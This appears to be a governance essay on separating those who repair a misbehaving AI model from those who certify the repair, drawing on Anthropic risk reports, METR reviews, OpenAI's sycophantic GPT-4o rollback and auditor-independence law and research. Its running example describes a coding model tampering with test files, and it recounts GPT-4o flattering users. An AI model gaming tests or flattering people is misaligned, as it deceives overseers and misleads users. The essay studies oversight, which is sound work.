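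Anthropic's rules on who may act as a reviewer are strict about money and personal ties. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in that organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, but Anthropic's example of this requirement is weak. It rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earns most of its income from them could still qualify. The rules don't list earlier work on the model or its safeguards as a conflict, though the general ban on conflicts of interest might cover it.

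Timing is a bigger problem with using this process to clear a fix. After the two executives approve the report, Anthropic gives it to the board and the trust, and sends it to external reviewers within a week of doing so. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, which can embarrass the company into a correction, but only after the decision has been made. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. To be useful for a repaired model, the review would have to finish even earlier, before anyone restores the model.

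### METR's disagreement with the August report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and updated its review to account for Anthropic's planned changes. METR disagreed with Anthropic again over the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

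Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it found a true figure above two plausible. METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

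The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty, since METR's own range for the acceleration ran from about 1.3 to 3. The two organisations had much the same evidence but disagreed about what to conclude from it and how to report it. Their dispute was about a risk assessment, not whether a repaired model could return to service, but it is relevant because a certifier faces the same kind of borderline result. An outsider who had read the private report could point out that Anthropic's public wording sounded more certain than the company was.

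METR published its review five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Outside pressure may not explain the announcement, because Anthropic gave a different reason and its own estimate had been close to the threshold since the summer.

Access and control over publication varied between METR's reviews. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions affected the evidence for them, but readers could check only part of its reasoning.

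The evaluators had much less information for a separate review of the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a certifier lacks managerial independence if the developer may suppress its verdict, even when the developer behaves well.

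The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and said that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators with this kind of access could learn of a repair while engineers were still making it, and could test the result before release if Anthropic asked them to or agreed to wait.

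### A failed safeguard that Anthropic assessed itself

The August report also describes a failure much closer to the kind that needs a fixer and a certifier. Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months, and outside vendors had vetted them.

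To find out how much harm the gap might have done, Anthropic then ran one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke dangerous answers.

Anthropic was responsible for the gap and also assessed its consequences, using its own model to read the messages. The count depends on how well that model recognises dangerous biology, and it is impossible to tell from the 1,197 hits how many it missed. But Anthropic disclosed the failure in detail and lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February. People who check their own organisation's work can report bad news, especially when they have promised to publish. A separate certifier could have tested the search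 by planting known dangerous messages among the ordinary ones.

Anthropic also had Claude review the company's broader assessment of misalignment risk, which covers the Claude model Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The review is included in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Claude costs little as an extra critic and may catch real errors. It would be a poor choice as the only critic, for the same reasons that apply to a copy of the model that wrote a fix.

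### How OpenAI released and withdrew a flattering model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The case is old by the field's standards, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

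The model did well in automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users tries a new version and the company compares their reactions with other people's. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand before release thought this one "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company trusted the test results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong. It wrote only that "we" decided, without naming the person or group that overrode the testers.

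The A/B tests also shared a flaw with the training, since both used user approval as a measure of quality. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that has learnt to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether they like it. The testers' misgivings were vague, but they didn't depend on user approval.

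The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was easy to clear because millions of people had already used the older version, and nobody had to decide whether a newly retrained model could be trusted.

OpenAI then promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and users seemed happy. The company also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let users volunteer for an early trial phase. These promises come closer to covering a behavioural fix than the *Preparedness Framework* does, but they don't require the people who approve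 the behaviour to be different from those who trained the model.

OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong but lacked the power to stop the launch. That supports giving testers a veto, or at least making whoever overrules them explain why in writing. The episode is not a simple case for separating fixers from certifiers, because OpenAI was releasing an ordinary update, and moving the same testers to a separate department without more authority would probably have changed nothing.

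### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice does have one rule on separating duties. The executive in charge of supporting and monitoring the company's risk work must not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. The code assigns assurance, another of its four risk responsibilities, to someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board's supervisory side whether the risk work is adequate.

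This would prevent the coding company's head of research from also serving as its chief risk officer, but the chief risk officer could still ask an engineer who worked on the repair to judge it. The separation applies to executives, while the person who reads the 300 test results may be several levels below them.

The code also requires providers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff. A provider may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been adequately assessed, or if it has searched properly for suitable evaluators and found none. If it finds none, it must allow for the additional uncertainty. The provider still certifies the model when outsiders supply evidence.

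A serious failure should at least reopen the assessment, because providers must update their report on a model when they have grounds to believe their earlier case for its safety no longer holds. The company bears that duty, but it can still assign the work to anyone it likes below the executive level.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits from 2028. Its independence terms cover the auditor's relationship with the developer, not how the developer divides work among its own staff. Suppose the coding company withdraws its model in March 2028, restores it in April, and the auditor arrives in November. The auditor may find that the repair was inadequate, but customers will already have run about 1.5 million sessions with the repaired model.

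More frequent audits would shorten the delay but not solve the whole problem. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own procedure will find nothing wrong if the procedure allows the fixer to certify the fix. Anthropic's voluntary reviews have the same limit. The company commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments, and the review explicitly does not assess whether the outcomes were good.

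It also matters which promises a company makes binding, particularly for models that it puts back into use internally before releasing them to customers. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when the technology changes every few months, but a rule about who may sign off a repair hardly depends on the technology.

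### An internal audit team

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2025), Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies employ internal auditors to check whether their risk management works. Internal auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Their role falls between that of a safety team that answers to management and an outside firm that visits once a year.

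Schuett uses a standard three-line model of corporate governance. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage its risks day to day. The second is specialists, such as a risk department, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. At the coding company, the training team would be in the first line and a separate certifying team would most naturally be in the second.

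Schuett argues that internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture, and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. Before a tester's objection turned out to matter in the GPT-4o case, such a team might have asked whether anyone had acted on testers' objections at previous launches.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as its staff's ability to recognise bad practices. The last limitation is serious in AI, where even specialists disagree about what a test result means. An auditor trained in finance could confirm that two different people had signed the form for the coding model, but might not notice that both had relied on the same faulty tampering detector.

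The internal auditors should not certify individual repairs either, although they may look like the most independent people available. If they approved the coding model's repair in April and the board asked them in November whether the company's system for clearing repairs was sound, they would be assessing their own decision. They can do more good by picking a sample of past repairs, finding out who made, tested and approved each one, and telling the board whenever one person had more than one of those roles in the same repair.

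## Why financial auditors may not audit their own work

US law requires a publicly traded company to have outside accountants check its yearly accounts. Investors rely on the accountants' opinion because they never see the books themselves. To keep accountants from assessing their own decisions, the law bars a firm that helped produce the figures from giving that opinion.

### What the rule forbids

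The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sets the test in its Rule 2-01. Auditors fail it if they cannot judge impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they cannot. In applying the test, SEC (2021) first considers whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

- creates a mutual or conflicting interest between auditor and client
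- puts auditors in the position of auditing their own work
- has the auditor acting as the client's manager or employee
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), applies these principles by listing services that a firm may not sell to a company while auditing it. Senator Paul Sarbanes explained most of these bans to the Senate in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002).

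| Service an auditor may not sell to an audit client | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Auditing one's own work |
| Designing or installing financial information systems | Auditing one's own work |
| Appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions | Auditing one's own work |
| Actuarial services, such as estimating future pension costs | Auditing one's own work |
| Running the client's internal audit | Auditing one's own work |
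| Management functions and human resources | Acting as management |
| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | Promoting the client's shares |
| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | Acting as an advocate |

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can add to the list or exempt individual cases. An auditor may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) approves them in advance.

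The SEC's version lets a firm provide the first five services in the table if it is reasonable to conclude that its audit will not examine the results. The ban on these services therefore depends on whether the firm would later check its own work. Under the same rule, an engineer at the coding company who built the billing system could certify the repaired model, but the engineer who wrote the tampering detector could not if the verdict relied on that detector.

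Other provisions limit how long individual partners can oversee a client's audits. The partner leading the audit and the partner reviewing it must both step down after five years, and the SEC then bars them from returning to either role for another five. The firm can keep the client indefinitely. Many witnesses wanted Congress to require firms to rotate too, but it only commissioned a study of the idea.

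A one-year cooling-off period also applies when auditors take senior jobs at a client. A firm may not audit a company if, for instance, the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm during the year before the new audit began. Sarbanes wanted to stop clients from tempting the audit team with the prospect of an immediate senior job. When people move from the client to the audit firm, the SEC bars them from auditing any period in which they worked for the client. That bar never expires, and a similar one would suit the engineer who designed the coding model's reward before joining the checking team.

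### Self-review and other threats to judgement

IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, defines a self-review threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier judgements or work that they now rely on, whether their own or that of someone else in their firm.

The code treats self-review separately from other threats, though one situation can create several. If the coding company's certifier will receive a bonus for returning the model to service this quarter, there is a self-interest threat. There is a familiarity threat if the certifier has worked happily with the training team for years and may be too accepting of its work. Promoting the repair to customers before certifying it creates an advocacy threat. An intimidation threat arises when pressure deters someone from being objective.

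An engineer could be free of all of these and still have a self-review problem. For example, an engineer on a fixed salary who is new to the team and has promised nobody anything may have proposed locking the test files to end the tampering. Certifying the repair would then mean judging their own idea. The company can deal with the bonus by changing how it pays people, and with familiarity by rotating them, but it can only fix self-review by having someone else judge the repair.

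The definition covers past verdicts as well as past work. If a certifier passes the coding model in April and the model tampers again in June, an honest assessment of the second repair may show that the certifier's April verdict was careless. Auditors face a similar problem, since each year's accounts build on figures that the same firm passed the year before. An AI developer can avoid it fairly easily by having a different certifier assess the second repair.

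IESBA lets accountants keep some work if they apply safeguards that reduce the threat to their independence to an acceptable level. The SEC's staff are stricter. Munter (2022), in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*, warned that safeguards cannot cure a breach of the SEC's independence rule, and that an auditor who avoids every banned service may still not be independent. The staff had seen firms treat the list of banned services as a checklist and ignore the general standard.

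### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was the seventh-largest publicly traded company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had been hiding losses and debts in partnerships that were supposedly independent. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, also provided internal auditing and consulting, an arrangement Enron called "an integrated audit". *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that Enron paid Andersen millions of dollars to help design some of the structures that Andersen then audited. In 2000 Andersen's fees were about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

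Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, thought Andersen's closeness to the company was a significant benefit, because Andersen saw the business every day and helped shape its most complex transactions from the start. Directors said Andersen never told them of any serious concerns. Yet Andersen's staff had many misgivings, which they expressed inside the firm while going along with the accounting. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

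Enron is weaker evidence against self-review than people often assume. Andersen was checking its own designs, but it was also earning about $1 million a week from Enron and working alongside Enron's managers, and nobody can say which of these kept it from speaking up. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee's account shows that Andersen's failure was partly a failure to report problems, since its staff had noticed many of them. The part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act most relevant to that failure may be section 301, which makes the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor and for settling disputes between the auditor and management.

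The idea of restricting auditors' consulting predates Enron's collapse. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* dates from November 2000, a year earlier. Sarbanes told the Senate that consulting had grown from 22 per cent of the five largest accounting firms' revenue in 1988 to 50 per cent in 1999, while accounting and auditing fell from 55 to 31 per cent. UCLA Anderson Review points out that Andersen had also done considerable consulting for Waste Management and WorldCom, two other audit clients that had accounting scandals.

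### The argument, step by step

The case for the ban can be set out as follows.

1. Auditors who find a fault in a system that they or their firm designed have to report their own side's mistake.
2. People in that position find fewer faults, or report fewer of those they find.
3. Investors know this and give the audit opinion less weight.
4. An audit is useful only if investors can rely on it, so the firm that designs a system should not audit it.

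Probably nobody would dispute that auditors who find a fault in their own work would have to report their own mistake. Whether they find or report fewer faults than other auditors is an empirical question. Either way, investors may discount the audit opinion because they cannot tell whether the auditor resisted the temptation to overlook or hide mistakes.

This is why the rules distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. IESBA calls the first "independence of mind", meaning that an auditor can reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's independence of mind. A scrupulous auditor who designed the client's systems may be independent in fact but not in appearance. An auditor who has secretly taken a bribe, but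 has no visible ties to the client, appears independent without being so.

Auditors can be biased without knowing it, so asking them whether they are biased is not a reliable test. Cook (1950) argued in an address that the most dangerous influences are those an accountant does not recognise, and that complete integrity does not protect against them. Regulators therefore restrict auditors' relationships, which they can observe, because they cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind.

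When an AI company tells customers that a model is safe again, the need to appear impartial is a good reason to use a separate certifier. That reason is weaker if only the company's own staff use the model, because the executive deciding on its return can question the fixer and read the test results. A rule requiring a separate certifier for every serious repair needs evidence that fixers are worse at judging their own work. It also assumes, though the four steps don't mention it, that separate certifiers catch at least as many extra faults by being impartial as they miss by knowing less about the repair.

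### What studies of consulting fees found

Researchers have mostly looked for signs of lost independence in companies' published accounts. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, examined the fees paid to auditors from 1995 to 2000 by companies that restated their accounts (corrected figures already published) and by similar companies that did not. If consulting corrupts audits, companies that buy more consulting from their auditor should restate more often.

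The researchers found no statistically significant link of this kind for the two services closest to self-review, designing financial information systems and internal auditing. This result does not support the Act's ban on those two services. The researchers found some link with non-audit services that companies had not specified. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services restated their accounts less often. Larger companies accounted for most of the significant results.

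Larcker and Richardson studied more than 5,000 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2000 and 2001, after companies began disclosing what they paid their auditors. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* reports that higher non-audit fees were associated with unusual accounting in only 8.5 per cent of cases, which clustered at companies with weak governance. Among other researchers, some have linked consulting to weaker independence, while others have found no effect and suggest that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation keeps auditors honest.

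Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, who co-wrote the restatement study, also criticized the SEC's 2000 rulemaking. She and a co-author objected that the SEC had treated the size of non-audit fees alone as a sign of lost independence. Her professorship was named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, a large accounting firm. That is a fair reason to read the study closely, but it doesn't make the results wrong. A regulator that applied the appearance test to researchers would lose some useful evidence.

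The fee studies are a poor guide to what happens when people check their own work. A company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error, so an auditor whose mistake nobody discovers looks like a good auditor in the data. Fees are also a crude measure of how much of its own work a firm is auditing, since it might earn very little from designing a system on which all the accounts depend. A large accounting firm can also assign different people to consulting and auditing. An engineer who certifies their own repair lacks even that separation, so experiments on individual judgement are more relevant to their case.

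This evidence does not show that consulting generally ruins audits, but the Larcker and Richardson result suggests that the danger is greatest where nobody else is watching closely. That is worrying for AI, because at most developers no outside body routinely checks the work of whoever cleared a repair.

### When knowing the system helps

Jaedicke's defence of Andersen resembles an academic idea called knowledge spillover, which later researchers trace to Simunic's *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984). The idea is that what a firm learns by consulting for a client can make its audit of that client better or cheaper. Someone who installed an accounting system knows which parts were difficult and where staff are likely to enter figures wrongly. Critics reply that consulting also draws time, attention and good staff away from auditing.

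Spillover and self-review can both be real, because they act on different parts of the job:

$$P(\text{fault reported}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{found})$$

Suppose the fixer finds 80 per cent of the faults left in the coding model but reports only 70 per cent of those, while an outsider finds 60 per cent and reports 95 per cent of those. The fixer then reports 56 per cent of all faults and the outsider 57 per cent. A study that compared only these totals would find almost no difference, although the fixer knows much more and the outsider is much more candid. Similar offsetting effects could explain the results for information systems in the study by Kinney and colleagues. They consider their tax result consistent with a net benefit from buying tax services from the auditor, though careful companies may just be more likely to buy tax advice from their auditors.

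If these invented figures are roughly right, the company should try to use both the fixer's knowledge and the independence of an outside certifier. The fixer can list every weakness they suspect, and the certifier can use that list, choose other tests and make the decision. If the list helped the certifier find 75 per cent of faults, the certifier would report 71 per cent of all faults. Inside knowledge is not enough on its own, since Andersen's staff had it at Enron and still didn't take their doubts to the board.

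### What carries over to AI

An auditor mostly judges past transactions against standards the profession has settled. The coding model's certifier has to predict how the model will behave in future sessions, with immature tests and no settled standards. Vague standards leave more room for a fixer's hopes to influence the verdict, but they also make the fixer's list of suspected weaknesses more useful to a separate certifier.

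Company accounts also contain predictions, such as the future cost of pensions, and checking them is the part of an audit most like certifying a model. Congress bars auditors from supplying actuarial estimates that they will then check, but the SEC lets them help a client understand the methods and assumptions behind such an estimate. Similarly, a certifier could explain to the training team what counts as tampering without suggesting how to retrain the model.

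The ban on contingent fees, which depend on the outcome of the work, transfers easily to AI certification. A certifier's pay should not depend on whether or when the model returns to service. The five-year rotation of audit partners needs more adjustment, because several generations of models can come and go in that time. A developer would do better to change the certifier after they have reviewed a certain number of repairs by the same team.

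*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes how outside auditors with deep access to confidential information could check the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. It adapts several rules from financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

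These measures address money and careers more than self-review. An evaluator could satisfy all of them and still certify a repair it had helped design. The proposal would also give auditors more technical independence by having them define their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating those the company chose.

Brundage and colleagues depart furthest from financial practice on timing. They warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Auditors would therefore state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true. Serious incidents and new releases would trigger new reviews. The coding model's certificate might name the exact version tested and the monitor running alongside it, and would expire if the company retrained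 the model or switched the monitor off.

The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could help evaluators cope with a shortage of specialists. US law already exempts very small accounting firms from partner rotation if the board reviews the affected audits at least every three years. A small AI evaluator could have a similar exemption, allowing it to keep its one expert on reward hacking if someone else periodically checks that expert's verdicts. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, so its recommendations deserve the same scrutiny it recommends for developers.

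Dependence on the client may be a harder problem in AI than it was in accounting. Evaluators usually get confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. An accounting firm that loses a client loses fees, but an AI evaluator may also lose access to the model and internal records, without which it can assess little. There are only a few other large developers it could work with.

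When Buck, of the research organisation Redwood, posted about outside risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, a commenter compared evaluators who depend on AI developers to Andersen, the auditor that could not risk upsetting Enron. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning but replied that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them. Few evaluators whose work requires inside access would survive that loss.

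Financial auditors also have a legal protection that AI evaluators lack. A public company that dismisses its auditor must hire another, because it cannot meet its reporting obligations without an audit. A developer that falls out with an evaluator over a repair can usually return the model to service without hiring a replacement.

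## Whether people misjudge the fixes they are responsible for

The case for a separate certifier rests largely on the psychological claim that people responsible for a fix tend to judge it more favourably than the evidence warrants, a tendency called self-certification bias here. Studies of auditors' fees couldn't settle whether this bias exists, but experiments on individuals and records from banks and a pollution regulator come closer to doing so.

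Suppose the engineer who retrained the coding model also runs the 300 test tasks and judges the results. A bad repair could get through in three ways. The engineer might deliberately misreport the results, for example by leaving out two sessions in which they saw the model tamper. The engineer might also favour the repair unconsciously. If the logs contain eight edits that could be either tampering or legitimate corrections, an engineer who badly wants the repair to have worked might honestly read most of them as corrections. Finally, the engineer might have a blind spot carried over from making the fix. Someone who has always pictured tampering as editing the test files will design the repair to prevent that and then test for nothing else. This could happen even to an engineer who didn't care whether the repair worked.

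A slight bias can change the verdict even when everyone is honest. If the company tolerates three cases of tampering in 300, a neutral reader who counts four of the eight doubtful edits as tampering will fail the model, while an engineer who counts only two will pass it.

A separate certifier partly remedies each problem. Someone with no stake in the repair has no reason to hide the two bad sessions, provided that nobody with a stake chose or pays that person. The certifier won't be attached to the repair, but may be attached to the people waiting for it. Separate certification is least certain to help with blind spots, because different people can make the same errors.

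### Attachment to one's own choice

The best-known experiment on responsibility for a failing decision is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw had 240 business students play an executive who allocates research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to back, learned how it had done, and divided another $20 million. Others took over after somebody else had made the first choice. Students who had backed a part that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while every other group gave the part chosen first less than $10 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment.

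The design fits the question because it varies whether people are judging their own decision or somebody else's, but the result has not replicated reliably. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), a replication with 365 participants, people simply put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online atlas entry on replications of Staw's paper, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. A later preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. The effect may be real in some settings, but the evidence is too weak to be the only basis for a company rule.

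Researchers also disagree about what causes the effect where it does appear. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue in *Preference-based escalation* that responsibility matters because of the preference that usually comes with it. People who chose an option mostly like it, whereas people who inherit one are a mixture of supporters and sceptics. If that is right, an engineer who argued for locking the test files but did not work on the repair could be as biased as the one who did. The company could ask possible certifiers which remedy they would have chosen before telling them which one the training team used.

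Research on escalation of commitment is mildly reassuring about letting engineers gather evidence on their own fixes. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) ran three experiments and, contrary to an earlier, widely cited study, found no bias in which information people looked for after a decision had gone badly. But choosing what to read about an investment is much easier than inventing a test that might break one's own fix.

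### Taking somebody's side

People can also lean towards a result because of whom they work for. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Their theory is that conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often don't realise how much they have been compromised.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* to test whether people with a conflict of interest know they are biased. In one, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that they were the company's auditor, and the other half that they worked for an investor considering putting money into it. Those in the company auditor's role approved the accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with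 21 per cent for those in the investor's role. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The eight-point gap is modest but striking, because the client was imaginary and no fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

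In the next experiment, the researchers divided 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They earned a $3 bonus for accuracy if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

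The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, but their estimates were $2.9 million above the experts'. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million, but they were $4.2 million below. This is good evidence that the agents favoured their own side unconsciously, since they gained nothing from a slanted private estimate and could lose the bonus. Asking certifiers to correct for their own bias will therefore probably not work. In the third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, 57 per cent of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 per cent of agents were that close.

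Neither how the agents were paid nor spending a few minutes getting to know the client made a significant difference to their private estimates. These findings are weak because each comparison had only about nine agents per cell, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. A greater limitation here is that the agents were valuing a company, not something they had made. They were more like an engineer who has told customers that the model will be back on Friday. Such an engineer could find it hard to read the logs neutrally even after playing no part in the repair.

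### Checkers who know better

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat took no part in running the factories they inspected. They had to meet technical standards, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat auditors' pollution measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. An audit often sold for less than it cost to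 take the samples, so some auditors presumably never took them. The discrepancy can therefore be explained without unconscious bias.

The researchers then ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to a new system. It made four changes:

- the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work
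- engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about their pollution.

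The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked became more accurate, even at plants still under the old system. These comparisons hint that the payments and rechecks each helped, but they weren't randomised, so they deserve less confidence than the main result.

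The Gujarat trial doesn't show that a separate certifier is better than the fixer, because every auditor in it, under either system, was a separate firm. The ordinary system does show that separation can help very little when the party under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. The coding company would have much the same system if its training team could hire whichever contractor it liked and drop one that refused to certify its repairs.

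A bank's loan officers were closer to the fixer's position, because they had to report on loans they managed themselves. In *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a multinational bank's lending to smaller businesses in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated its risk each month from 1 (safest) to 5. A bad rating could therefore reflect badly on the officer who had set up the loan. The bank recommended moving each firm to a new officer after three years, so officers could predict roughly when a successor would see their files.

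The records covered 100 officers and 1,248 firms. Near the end of an officer's second year with a firm, firms rated 1 and firms rated 2 were equally likely to default, once the researchers allowed for the ratings other banks had given them. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the gap in default rates was 28 percentage points. Ratings also became more informative for firms that ended up keeping the same officer, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. A computer-generated rating that officers could not adjust showed no such change.

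The officers had evidently been able to judge these firms better than their earlier ratings suggested. Fear of a successor may have made some of them look harder, but Hertzberg and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to officers suppressing bad news, and career records support this explanation. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 per cent fewer firms, while newly arrived officers who downgraded one suffered no such penalty. The pattern was also stronger among officers who had originated more lending, as one would expect if they were protecting their own earlier decisions.

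In this case the judge and the way the bank paid stayed the same, but the chance that someone else would later check the judgement changed. A developer could copy this cheaply by telling its engineers that a different team will re-examine a random sample of repairs three months after they go live. That would discourage an engineer from leaving out two bad sessions, but it would do little at the time about a blind spot, because the engineer doesn't know there is anything to disclose.

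A later check also needs a record of what the fixer tested. *Costs of Job Rotation* (2020), another study of loan officers, points out that when information can't be verified, a bank can't tell whether the officer or the successor is to blame, and rotation can then make people work less hard. The coding company should keep the exact weights it tested, the tasks and the complete logs. Otherwise, a second team that finds the model tampering won't be able to tell whether the fixer could have seen it.

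### Adding a judge who gains nothing from approval

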